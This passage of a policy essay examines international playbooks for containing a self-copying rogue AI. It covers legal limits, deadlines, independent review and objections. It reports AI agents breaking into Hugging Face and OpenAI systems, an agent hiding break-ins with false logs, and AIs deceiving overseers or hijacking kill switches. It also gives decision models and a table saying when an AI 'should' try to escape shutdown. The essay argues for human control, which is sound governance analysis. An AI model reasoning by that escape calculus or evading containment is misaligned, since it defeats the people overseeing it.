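Each of these has a weakness. Only precise triggers protect people. A co-signature from a friendly autocracy means little, and a neighbor may have its own motives. Rosson and Anthonio count 18 shutdowns in 2025 that seven perpetrators imposed on people across a border. That June, Cambodia cut off internet service from Thailand during a border dispute, after Thai officials threatened to cut it off themselves. Waiting for a foreign signature would also delay the response to a real emergency, so the co-signature rule suits disconnecting a region better than suspending a few accounts.

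Public notice does not always keep shutdowns rare. Indian law requires officials to publish shutdown orders, yet India had more internet shutdowns in 2025 than any country except Myanmar. That was still India's lowest total since 2017, and a published order at least gives journalists and courts something specific to challenge. The government in the example could still lie in its notice, but it would have to name servers that other people could look for.

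Bangladeshi authorities have proposed a much simpler protection, a law against shutting down or restricting any telecommunications connection or internet access "under any circumstance." Such a law would remove emergencies as a pretext for shutdowns. Taken literally, it would also stop a carrier from blocking the address of a server that was attacking hospitals.

### Whether governments need the excuse

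Governments that want to shut down the internet can already cite many reasons, and some give none. The Taliban said they were curbing immorality when they cut off Afghanistan's internet in 2025. Iraq has shut down internet access during national exams every year since 2016. Myanmar's military government imposed 76 shutdowns in 2025, and an AI playbook would probably have made little difference.

This reply is convincing for governments that face few legal limits, but weaker for those that have to persuade a court, a parliament or a skeptical press. Seven countries joined the coalition's list for the first time in 2025, and several of them acted under specific laws or emergency declarations. Papua New Guinea's minister used his country's new security law. Panama suspended internet and mobile service in one province for nearly two weeks during a state of emergency. The US Supreme Court upheld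 the law behind TikTok's brief suspension on national security grounds. Countries like these would gain most from a respectable new legal basis, so a badly written playbook could do the most damage there, although their courts would also be the most likely to enforce its limits.

Defenders of playbooks can also point out that governments have power even without a plan. In June 2026, the US government used an export rule to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and customers everywhere lost access. A law written for the purpose could have allowed a narrower order and set an end date. Participants in RAND's exercises wanted to shut down suspect systems even though they thought the United States had no plan to do so, which suggests that leaders without defined powers might improvise.

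But a power written into law can still be vague. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, would let the homeland security secretary order a model shut down. According to Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, it defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. On its own, that definition could cover a coding agent that deleted a customer's files, even if its operator could stop it at any moment. The bill's sponsors say it is aimed at catastrophic harm from the most powerful models, so its reach would depend largely on how strictly officials and courts applied those limits.

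The secretary would have to consult two other senior officials before ordering a shutdown, so Townhall's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026) overstates the secretary's freedom when it objects that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim." But those officials serve the same president as the secretary, so they would be a weak independent check. The most likely abuse is that an administration would use the bill to punish an AI company it disliked. It could not use the bill to cut off a city's internet, because the bill applies to developers. SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026) reports that the bill requires developers to preserve forensic records of an incident, which would at least give the company evidence for a later court case.

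### Suspicion of global control

Some American commentators go further and suspect that warnings about rogue AI are a pretext. Dragu (2025) writes in *The New American*, a conservative magazine, that raising the alarm about world government is "no longer fringe." In the same magazine, Dragu (2026) asks whether predictions of human extinction are an excuse for global control, and Kyrylenko (2026) asks whether fear of rogue AI is part of a new "globalist push."

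Greenfield (2026), in *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*, points to American campaigners who have worked with Chinese academics involved in AI governance, and to the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which wants a treaty between the United States and China. The coalition proposes a global federal organization with exclusive control over all potentially dangerous AI research, and would let the process for creating it also address other global problems, such as climate change.

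Others suspect a commercial motive. The Daily Wire presents Anthropic's public warnings as an example of powerful companies manipulating opinion to get more government involvement. From the left, *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that corporations are deliberately creating a panic to invite regulation that protects existing power structures. After the Hugging Face break-in, some commentators wondered whether OpenAI was advertising its models' abilities because a rival was getting so much attention.

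Greenfield is right that some campaigners want a powerful global authority. His evidence weakens the case for that authority more than the case for containment playbooks, most of which would leave each government in charge of the servers on its own territory. Suspicion of commercial motives is also reasonable, since AI companies could benefit from rules that smaller competitors struggle to meet. But a company's motive for publicizing a danger does not show that the danger is not real. Hugging Face reported the break-in to its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

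Official US policy reflects a similar suspicion. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told an audience in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI," Common Dreams reported. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* argues that he has not explained how guarding national sovereignty would protect Americans from disasters that cross borders, such as a cyberthreat that copies itself and keeps adapting.

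Fear of global control makes safeguards against abuse harder to negotiate. Requiring a foreign co-signature on emergency decisions would be one of the better ways to stop a government from falsely claiming that an AI has gone rogue in order to silence its opponents. But Americans who already fear global control would see the requirement as a foreign veto over US emergency decisions. The United States might accept a rule that let foreign experts examine the evidence and publish their disagreement but left the final decision to each government. This would protect less against abuse, but a government would still risk other countries saying publicly that they had found no rogue AI.

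## Time limits, proportionality and review

A government might accept limits on what it can order in an emergency, and for how long, even if it would refuse a foreign veto over its decisions. Many governments accepted such limits decades ago by joining the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a United Nations treaty. France and Canada are parties to it, but China has signed it without ratifying it, so a playbook for all three countries would have to include the limits in its own text.

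### Restricting a right and suspending it

Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information, but a government may restrict that freedom even in ordinary times. *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), sets out the conditions. The restriction must have a basis in a clear, public law and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as national security or public order. It must also be non-discriminatory and the least intrusive option available. The government must show that the restriction meets all these conditions.

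Article 4 lets a government go further and suspend some of its obligations, a step called derogation. It may do so only after officially proclaiming an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must immediately tell the other parties what it has suspended and why, and tell them again when the suspension ends. It can never suspend the right to life, so a government that cut a region's power knowing that patients on life support would die could not use Article 4 to excuse their deaths.

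The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) are the most detailed guide to these articles, though they do not bind governments. They require a threat to the life of the nation to affect the whole population and to endanger people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic working of its institutions. Three copies of a model that have hurt nobody would not meet this test, so France would have to start with ordinary restrictions.

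The Siracusa Principles require governments to have legal procedures in place for proclaiming an emergency before one happens, which supports the use of playbooks. But two of their rules for derogation fit badly with early containment. Officials must assess the need for each measure individually, and no one makes that assessment when a circuit-breaker trips automatically. Each measure must also address an actual or imminent danger, not just an "apprehension of potential danger". A playbook can avoid both problems by keeping its automatic and early measures small enough to count as ordinary restrictions rather than derogations.

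Disconnecting a region is much harder to justify. OHCHR holds that blanket internet shutdowns are never acceptable, even against a genuine threat. It also holds that human rights law limits the powers that the International Telecommunication Union's constitution gives states to cut off communications, so France could not rely on those powers alone. OHCHR was writing about shutdowns aimed at people, before anyone had to contain a self-copying AI. A government could fairly argue that its own aim was different, but the shutdown would do the same harm to people who couldn't call an ambulance.

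### Rules for containment

| Test | Rule for a playbook |
|---|---|
| Legality | Publish the triggers, the permitted measures and who may order them before any incident |
| Necessity | State in each order why a narrower measure would probably fail |
| Proportionality | Prefer an account to a server, a server to a cluster, and a cluster to a data center or network; put an end time on every order |
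| Non-discrimination | Choose targets by technical evidence, and apply the same identity checks to every customer who rents more than a set amount of computing |

Officials should choose the narrowest measure that is likely to work, but they don't have to try every step in turn. If an AI has already left the account it started in, officials can go straight to isolating the cluster.

Filtering network addresses needs particular care because lawful services may share them. OHCHR describes a case in which Russia blocked an illegal website and made a lawful one unreachable as a side effect. The European Court of Human Rights found that this violated freedom of expression. Before filtering a shared address, a carrier should check who else uses it and, if possible, move them to another address.

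Emergency services need exemptions from internet shutdowns, including for their staff at home. During some shutdowns, hospitals that couldn't reach their doctors installed loudspeakers to call them, according to UN News' *Internet shutdowns impact human rights, economy, and day to day life*. But an AI could use an exempt connection, so engineers should monitor these connections and limit them to known users and essential traffic.

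OHCHR's requirements include announcing shutdowns to the public in advance, but an AI that reads the news could escape before the order took effect. Governments could instead publish a playbook's general rules beforehand and announce each order as it takes effect.

### Deadlines and dormant copies

A sunset clause ends a power or measure on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, so officials can't keep a city offline by doing nothing. But Gruetzemacher would keep containment in place until the AI is neutralized. If the deadline arrives before investigators have finished, restoring the city's access could also reconnect dormant copies of the AI.

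More time helps only if investigators use it to search. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a dormant copy remains, and a week's search would find and remove it with probability *d*. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If releasing a remaining copy would cause a loss *L*, and another week of containment costs *C*, the extra week is worthwhile when

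*p* > *C* / (*dL*)

With invented figures of $10 million for *C*, $400 million for *L* and 50 percent for *d*, officials should continue searching while *p* is above 5 percent. If *p* starts at 20 percent, it falls to about 11 percent after one unsuccessful search, 6 percent after two and 3 percent after three, so they should release the site after the third.

If nobody searches, *d* is zero and *p* stays at 20 percent however long the network is quiet. Extending the measure by another week then only postpones the danger. Officials would have to accept the risk or keep the measure indefinitely, and they should make that choice openly instead of renewing a temporary order every week.

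### Four ways to end containment

If containment orders had short terms and officials could renew them only with fresh evidence, officials would have to keep searching. Renewal should not require new activity by the AI, because the AI could then outlast the order by staying quiet. Investigators could instead keep a list of places where a copy might remain, such as unexamined disks and stolen credentials that nobody has revoked. To renew the order, officials would have to show that investigators had shortened the list or found a specific reason to add to it, and a lack of proof that the AI was gone would not be enough.

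Requiring larger majorities for later extensions makes emergency powers politically harder to renew. South Africa's constitution, reproduced by Acts Online, limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60 percent of all members. The constitution's bill of rights, *Chapter 2*, requires the Assembly to hold a public debate before voting.

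Requiring a legislative vote to extend a measure suits one that affects millions of people, who deserve a say in how long it lasts, more than the quarantine of a few servers. A vote depends on political support as well as evidence, so a party with 60 percent of the seats could extend a needless shutdown, and a minority could end a necessary one. The requirement would also add little protection in China, where the legislature rarely opposes the leadership.

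In a staged release, systems return in Gruetzemacher's diagnostic safe mode before they regain full access. He suggests that AI data centers may benefit from versions of this mode built specifically for these incidents. Responders can also switch from one measure to another. For example, if they cut a site's power to contain an AI, they could disconnect its network before turning the power back on. Replacing computing and network equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but while replacement is affordable for a dozen servers, it is not for a country's phones and laptops.

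A copy might behave well in safe mode while waiting for full access, so investigators should examine its files on disconnected machines and not rely on its answers to their questions.

An emergency power and each measure taken under it can have separate time limits. A valid emergency does not make every measure lawful, as Nigel Rodley pointed out at a meeting of the United Nations Human Rights Committee. He cited a European judgment against Turkey, which had validly declared an emergency but acted unlawfully when it waived a 15-day limit on holding people before they saw a judge. In a containment playbook, the power to isolate clusters might last a month, and each use of it a day. Officials could then reconnect a cluster on the second day and still isolate it again within minutes if a copy of the AI resumed running.

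That answers much of Gruetzemacher's objection, because responders would be better prepared than when the incident began. But separate deadlines don't guarantee that an emergency will end. In Israel, the legislature can renew a state of emergency annually, and the government's emergency regulations last three months unless the legislature extends them. According to *Permanent Emergency*, renewal has nevertheless become routine.

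The best combination would be measures that expire quickly, a somewhat longer-lasting power to order them, and a rule that the next narrower measure replaces an expired order. If officials missed the deadline to renew an order covering a whole data center, customers on its other servers would regain service, but the servers known to have held copies of the AI would stay isolated. Those servers could remain isolated until investigators had wiped or replaced their disks, and any customer who objected could go to court.

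### After the incident

A review needs logs that neither the AI nor the officials under review can change. Cloud companies should copy these logs to a separate system when they first isolate a server. The review also needs an investigator who did not give the order and does not report to whoever did. OHCHR notes criticism that the review mechanism for India's shutdown orders is not independent of the executive.

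The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much access matters. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, and OpenAI raised the total to about 1,300 after they pointed out gaps. They write that the later visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report.

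OpenAI limited the investigation to events from June 26 through July 13, so it did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigation also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's infrastructure data directly. They analyzed the records using agents based on another model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that this model had misled them.

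Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. But they acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgments about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

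METR, which employs two of the three investigators, had already asked for more access, with outside experts able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and examine training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing narrower findings sooner. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access that US plane crash investigators have. The reader argued that if companies won't agree, the law should require this access for incidents above a set severity.

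The public may not see the evidence even when reviewers have good access to it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not an incident investigation, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and reviewers of a containment action should have at least the same rights.

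The published finding should address separately whether the alarm was true and whether the order was reasonable given what officials knew. Officials who ordered a large shutdown at the 11 percent threshold in the earlier example would expect the alarm to be false about nine times in ten. Punishing them for every false alarm would make them hesitate over the next alarm, but they could act carelessly if nobody ever examined their reasons.

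The Covenant requires governments to provide an effective remedy to people whose rights they violate, but the remedy may come late. OHCHR reports that a West African court ordered Togo to compensate a petitioner for a three-day shutdown that had happened almost three years earlier. Some judges drop a case once service returns. A playbook could set a payment for each hour of lost service and allow larger claims for proven harm.

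Governments should compensate innocent customers whether or not the alarm was true. The Siracusa Principles call for compensating people who suffer injustice, which might not include a clinic that lost its network because of a lawful, correct order. A government that had to pay only for false alarms would also save money whenever the review found the alarm was true.

### The first hours and weeks in three countries

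Suppose a French cloud company finds the first copy, and one copy later turns out to have reached neighboring machines.

| Time | Action | Limit or check |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The French company suspends the accounts, isolates the servers and copies the disks and logs | Lapses after 24 hours unless the national authority confirms it |
| Hour 1 | The developer says it cannot control the copy; France alerts Canada and China | The French company tells the account holder how to object |
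| Hour 24 | The other two companies have found copies and isolated them; clouds in all three countries check the identities of new large customers | Checks end after 72 hours unless renewed |
| Hour 30 | France isolates the cluster that the copy has reached; a clinic that uses it switches to a backup | Order lasts 24 hours; a duty judge reviews it within six |
| Hour 54 | All but 12 of the cluster's machines pass inspection and restart in safe mode | Order narrows to the 12 machines |
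| Week 1 | The governments publish what they isolated and why | Foreign experts can examine the evidence and publish their disagreement |
| Weeks 2–4 | Investigators search for other copies; staff replace the 12 machines' disks | Each weekly renewal needs a shorter list of unchecked places, or a specific reason for adding to it |
| Day 30 | The power to isolate clusters expires | Legislatures may extend it by a simple majority, and after that by 60 percent |
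| Week 6 | Reviewers publish their first findings | Customers who lost service receive the hourly payment |
| Month 6 | Reviewers publish a full report | Courts can still rule on the orders |

If a careless customer came forward on the second morning and accounted for every copy, the companies could restore the accounts that day. The reviewers would still examine the episode, but the governments would have no reason to keep the power for a month.

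### Which safeguards cost time

Critics can object that requiring a court hearing before anyone could isolate a server would delay containment too long. The hearing might take longer than the hour or so that OpenAI's agents needed to get from stolen secrets to full control of a machine.

Most of the safeguards in the table would not delay the first action. Governments would pass the law, map which hospitals depend on each site and arrange backups months beforehand. Expiry, judicial review, publication, investigation and compensation would come after the order. These later safeguards may still make an official hesitate, which is another reason for reviewers to judge the decision by what the official knew at the time.

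Checking for a narrower measure and obtaining independent approval take time during an incident. The check can be short if the playbook already ranks the measures. Approval is harder to speed up, because OHCHR wants a court or another independent body to authorize every internet shutdown in advance. However, OHCHR's definition of a shutdown concerns large numbers of people losing online communication, so isolating a server or cluster would not usually count. Officials could isolate it first and have a judge review the decision within hours.

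Disconnecting a region would count, and the delay for a hearing is worth accepting in that case, because disconnection would do people serious and immediate harm and might not contain an AI with copies inside and outside the region. A judge on call could hear the evidence during the time carriers need to prepare the disconnection.

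## Objections that playbooks would fail or do harm

Even a playbook with time limits, judges and reviewers might fail to stop a rogue AI, or might make one more dangerous. The argument for having a playbook depends on five premises:

1. A rogue AI could spread faster than governments can negotiate.
2. Containing it early would cost much less than containing it late.
3. Containing it would take several countries.
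4. An agreement made in advance would let those countries act in time.
5. The agreed measures would work against a capable AI.

Gruetzemacher supports the first and third premises. Vermeer supports the fourth but doubts the fifth, at least for an AI that has already spread worldwide. Some objections to these premises would defeat any playbook, while others apply only to a badly designed one.

### Speed and early action

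Suppose three copies of an AI are running when someone raises the alarm, and governments would need six hours to stop them with a playbook or a week without one. The table shows how many copies there would be at each of those times, at three invented growth rates.

| Time for the copies to double | After six hours | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | As many as the AI can find machines for | The same |
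| One day | 3 or 4 | 384 |
| Two months | 3 | 3 |

A playbook would make a large difference only against an AI that spreads at a moderate speed. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on other computers before people detect it and issue an order. Some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. A playbook that waits for a human decision would fail against an agent that fast, though an automatic measure might still help. A slow AI would leave time to negotiate, but officials would still benefit from having a plan because they would not know at first how fast it was spreading.

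Acting early may also be impossible if nobody notices the escape. In Colgan and colleagues' American scenario, the agent uses false logs to hide several weeks of break-ins. A playbook can shorten only the time between the alarm and the response, which begins after those weeks have passed. Governments that paid for a playbook but neglected monitoring would get much less from it than the second premise suggests.

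### Whether several countries are needed

In September 2026 the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes one argument against the switch, that superintelligences created in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. This is a good objection to relying on a national switch, but it supports the third premise. It also counts against an international playbook that leaves out the United States, where many leading developers are.

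The United States could stop many incidents by itself, because it has authority over those developers and a large share of the world's data centers. But Colgan and colleagues point out that even cutting electricity would fail if the agent had access to computers outside American jurisdiction. The third premise therefore holds only for an AI that has crossed a border. A country needs a domestic plan in either case, because its international partners would depend on it to act on its own territory.

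### Whether rivals would keep to the plan

Governments might sign a playbook and ignore it in a crisis. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will break treaties that halt AI development unless someone threatens force. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. It contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff, in which the fear of retaliation gives each side a reason to wait. In the modeled race, the winner dominates its rivals so completely that they can't retaliate, and a country that waits doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely.

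Both arguments are about giving up an advantage over a rival. An AI that nobody controls gives its host country no such advantage and may be attacking it. Suppose isolating some servers would cost China $1 million and prevent $10 million of damage in China. It should isolate them whatever France does. But suppose closing all its large data centers would cost China $10 billion and would prevent $15 billion of damage only if the United States closed its own too. Each government might then wait for the other, or suspect that the alarm was a trick to slow its AI industry.

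Rivalry between countries is a serious objection to a playbook that depends on large, simultaneous sacrifices, but a weak one if the playbook begins with steps each country would want to take anyway.

### Whether the plan would fit the incident

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that no static solution can keep pace with AI systems that are automating AI research, because new problems would keep appearing. A containment plan could become outdated for the same reason. A plan to suspend cloud accounts, for example, would do little against copies on home computers.

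Feldgoise and colleagues also stress that different incidents need different kill switches. Blocking a criminal who uses a commercial model might take only an address filter or a limit on access. An agent that escaped without its operator's knowledge might require several broader measures and more coordination. They suggest questions to answer before issuing an order:

- Where is the incident coming from?
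- What is the least disruptive way to stop it?
- Who controls that mechanism, and how can officials reach them?
- How will anyone check that it worked?

This objection applies only to playbooks that prescribe one sequence of measures. A playbook can instead require answers to these questions and still settle in advance who has legal authority and whom to call, since these are slow to work out in a crisis but change little between incidents.

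### Plans that nobody exercises

Even a flexible plan goes out of date as the people it names change jobs. Suppose it needs one named person at each of ten companies, and a fifth of such people change jobs every year, independently of one another. After a year, the chance that all ten names are still right is about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰). If the plan named two people at each company and the list were updated every three months, the chance of having at least one correct name at every company would never fall below about 97 percent.

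*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses how well countries can respond to AI incidents. It has separate criteria for whether a country has an emergency plan that covers AI and whether it has held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. The distinction is useful because a government could meet the first criterion with a plan that no one has looked at since it was published.

Discussions like Smith and colleagues' two-hour exercises can show whether leaders agree on what to do, but not whether a cloud company's night staff know how to isolate a server. A better test would be to put a harmless program on rented servers in three countries, without warning the staff on duty, and measure how long the companies take to isolate it. Playbook decay is therefore a reason to pay for exercises, and a playbook without a budget for them may not be worth signing.

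### Whether the measures would stop a capable AI

The fifth premise, that people could regain control of an escaped AI, is the weakest. Hendrycks and colleagues write that if a single powerful AI gets loose, "there may be no wrestling back control." Gruetzemacher agrees that no response would work against some escapes, and Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

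No playbook can answer this objection for an AI that people cannot contain. But that would be a reason to have no playbook only if nearly every escaped AI were impossible to contain. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could be contained, because OpenAI could still stop them by shutting down the test that was running them. The objection does show that a playbook needs a rule for when to abandon a measure. Without one, officials might keep a region offline for weeks after the AI had found a way around the block.

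For an AI of middling ability, the main worry is that it would interfere with the response. Colgan and colleagues describe a ladder of six responses, from monitoring to cutting grid power. The last step matters only if the earlier ones fail, which could happen for four reasons:

- The developer refuses to act.
- The developer is unable to act.
- The AI has turned the company's own systems against it.
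- Nobody can agree quickly enough that control is gone.

Colgan and colleagues argue that a hostile AI would try to cause all four problems at once. It could deceive or threaten the people in charge, or break into the systems that carry the shutdown order. Treating the problems as independent would therefore greatly understate the risk. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of occurring, for example, all four would happen together only once in 10,000 incidents.

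The best reply is to include some measures that don't depend on systems the AI may have compromised. A technician with a printed list of servers and a phone outside the company's network can unplug a cable even if every screen in the building shows false information. The technician would need a way to check that the order was genuine, such as calling back on a known number, since an AI might imitate an official's voice.

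### Whether an AI could use the plan

An AI could read a published playbook and prepare for it, for example by hiding copies of itself in countries that hadn't signed. Keeping the operational details secret would help, but an AI that had broken into a company's email might find them there. A good playbook should therefore still work if the AI has read it, as unplugging a cable does, since the AI can't send data through the cable afterward even if it knew the step was coming. This objection defeats plans that rely on surprise, and it gives the signatories a reason to recruit the countries where an AI could hide most easily.

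Published playbooks might also influence AI systems during training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that writing about AI can be self-fulfilling, making models trained on it better or worse behaved. A playbook full of scenarios in which AIs resist shutdown might therefore encourage models to resist it. However, one playbook would be a tiny part of a model's training text, and developers could leave it out.

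A mechanism for cutting off an AI could itself be hijacked. Vermeer considers building a kill switch into digital vermin, self-copying programs that would compete with a rogue AI for computing power, but warns that the AI might find the switch and use it against them. Internet routing has a similar weakness because some networks use digital certificates to verify one another's routes. Anyone who took over the authority that issues the certificates could make those networks reject genuine routes.

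This argument is strong against a master switch that could disconnect many companies at once, but much weaker against a playbook built on what companies can already do. A cloud company can isolate a customer's servers today, so agreeing on when it should do so adds no new switch. The agreement does create a new kind of order that an attacker could forge, which is another reason to confirm orders by phone.

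### False confidence

Officials and developers who believe they can contain an escaped AI may do less to prevent an escape. If a playbook averts a fraction *f* of the loss from each escape, it does more harm than good once it multiplies the number of escapes by more than

1 / (1 − *f*)

A playbook that averted 30 percent of the loss from each escape would have to cause 43 percent more escapes to cancel its benefit, while one that averted only 5 percent would have to cause just over 5 percent more. A playbook is therefore most likely to do net harm when it averts little of the loss but everyone trusts it.

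Containment plans could make developers careless, though nobody has measured whether they do. Competition already gives developers reasons to take risks. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that in an AI race, officials might accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

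Regulators could limit false confidence by requiring developers to justify each release on the assumption that containment will fail. Independent tests would also help. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Officials who saw similar findings about their own playbook would probably trust it less. With these safeguards, false confidence is more an objection to how governments use a playbook than to having one.

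### Whether a playbook would provoke an AI or deter it

Preparing to shut down rogue AIs might also give an AI a reason to rebel before the preparations were complete. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under current law, people and highly capable AIs with different goals would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if neither attacked, but each would do better by attacking, whatever the other did.

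A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals has an ordinary incentive to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI expects this and resists, which makes people try harder to shut it down. Threatening it with penalties does little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

Gruetzemacher claims that a credible threat of containment does deter an AI from trying to seize control. The AI would be less certain of success if people had hardened their infrastructure and were ready to contain it. The threat is credible only if leaders would carry it out, so reducing the harm from shutdowns would also strengthen deterrence. But he writes that an AI that knows it will soon be replaced may take significant risks, which is close to Salib and Goldstein's objection.

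*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) presents a model that helps explain when each claim would hold. An AI receives one unit of reward in each period that it keeps running, and it values each later period at a fraction *γ* of the one before. In every period, people have a chance *s* of permanently shutting it down. The AI can accept that risk, or give up *k* units of reward to escape human control and never face shutdown again.

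In Saklakov's model, which assumes that an escape always succeeds, a greater threat of shutdown makes escape more attractive. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.99 and a shutdown risk *s* of 1 percent, the AI should escape if it would lose less than about 49 units by doing so. If *s* rises to 5 percent, the threshold rises to about 82.

Containment can be added to the model by supposing that an escape succeeds with probability *q* and that a failed attempt ends the AI. Escape is then worthwhile when

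*qγ* / (1 − *γ*) − *k* > 1 / (1 − *γ*(1 − *s*))

The left side is the value of trying to escape, and the right side is the value of staying under control. The table uses a *γ* of 0.99 and leaves out the cost *k*.

| Chance per period that people shut down an obedient AI | The AI should try to escape if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 100% | 1% |

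Suppose obedient AIs face a 1 percent chance of shutdown and an escape has a 60 percent chance of success, so escape is worthwhile. If a playbook cuts the chance of success to 30 percent, the AI should stay put, as Gruetzemacher predicts. But if the same effort makes people so nervous that they shut down obedient AIs five times as often, a 30 percent chance is more than enough to make escape worthwhile, and the playbook has provoked the AI to attempt it. In the last row, the AI is certain to lose its place after one period, so almost no level of containment would deter it from trying to escape, though containment might still stop it.

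A playbook is therefore more likely to deter if its measures apply only to AIs that have left human control. Governments can't promise that obedient AIs will never be shut down, because people need to be able to correct or replace a faulty system. Salib and Goldstein doubt that an AI would believe such a promise anyway. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that peaceful trade would be worth more to them than conflict. Granting these rights would be a much larger legal change than adopting a containment playbook.

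If governments announced that escape would become much harder next year, an AI considering escape would have a reason to act before then. Governments could reduce this danger by starting with measures that companies can use immediately and announcing others only when they are ready.

These models describe an AI that plans far ahead and tries to keep running. They explain little about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which Wijk and colleagues found were mainly trying to cheat on a test. It isn't clear that the threat of containment or the fear of shutdown would have changed what those agents did. The possibility that a playbook would provoke an AI is a reason to design it carefully, but there isn't yet enough evidence to reject playbooks on that basis.

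### Prevention, hardening and acting alone

Critics who reject playbooks need another way to deal with a rogue AI. The table compares three alternatives on the same five premises.

| Premise | Prevention first | Hardening infrastructure | Single states ready to act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces negotiation | Leaves more time, because it acts before an escape | Slows the AI without any negotiation | Avoids negotiating during a crisis |
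| Early action is cheaper | Acts earliest of all | Makes action cheaper at any stage | Sabotages a dangerous project before completion |
| Several countries are needed | Yes, every country that could build such an AI | Helps one country, but works better worldwide | No, though other states may retaliate |
| Advance agreement gives speed | Needs agreement, but can take longer to reach it | Needs little agreement | Needs rivals to understand one another's threats |
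| Measures work against a capable AI | Doesn't have to, if prevention succeeds | Perhaps, where physical limits bind the AI | Better against a project than an escaped AI |

Vermeer puts prevention first but also recommends planning with other countries before a crisis. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a reason not to rely on prevention alone. He draws on Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that failures in complex, tightly connected systems combine in unforeseen ways, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI to produce such accidents.

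Jackson's own answer is resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it. He compares the competition over AI to a marathon in which accidents weigh the runners down. A country that adopted AI later but handled accidents better could overtake one that started faster, so even a government with no interest in international cooperation has a reason to harden its infrastructure.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience over racing to AGI or restricting progress toward it, although it is mainly concerned with AI-fueled conflict between states. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (Vermeer and Heitzenrater) argues that even a superintelligence would be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics.

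Gruetzemacher builds on that idea. He would have large power systems keep a manual shutoff that no hacker could block, and require two people to authorize a restart in person. He would also consider monitoring the equipment used to engineer dangerous germs. If an escaped AI had fewer ways to do harm, officials would have less to shut down.

Hardening avoids several objections to playbooks, since it needs no trigger, no emergency order and little trust between rivals. But it doesn't remove an AI already running on someone's servers, and an AI might still get past a manual control by persuading the people who operate the control. Gruetzemacher concedes that the work would take significant resources, that it's unclear which organization could manage it, and that many of the measures might achieve little unless countries adopted them worldwide.

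Hendrycks and colleagues are the main advocates of states being ready to act alone. Their strategy, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is deterrence by sabotage. States would threaten any other state that tried to dominate the world with AI, or risked losing control of it, with measures escalating from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, if necessary, strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would stabilize the situation "without lengthy treaty negotiations".

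*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers two objections to deterrence. The first is that it could escalate into military conflict, although a race to AGI could too. The second is that deterrence might lead countries to train AIs to act against their rivals, and therefore against a large part of humanity, which could make the AIs more likely to seek power. But countries might train AIs to favor their own interests anyway, so the size of this effect is unclear.

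The larger problem for containment is that a threat of sabotage works only on a government that controls the AI. In the three-country case, no government would control the AI, so France would have nobody to deter.

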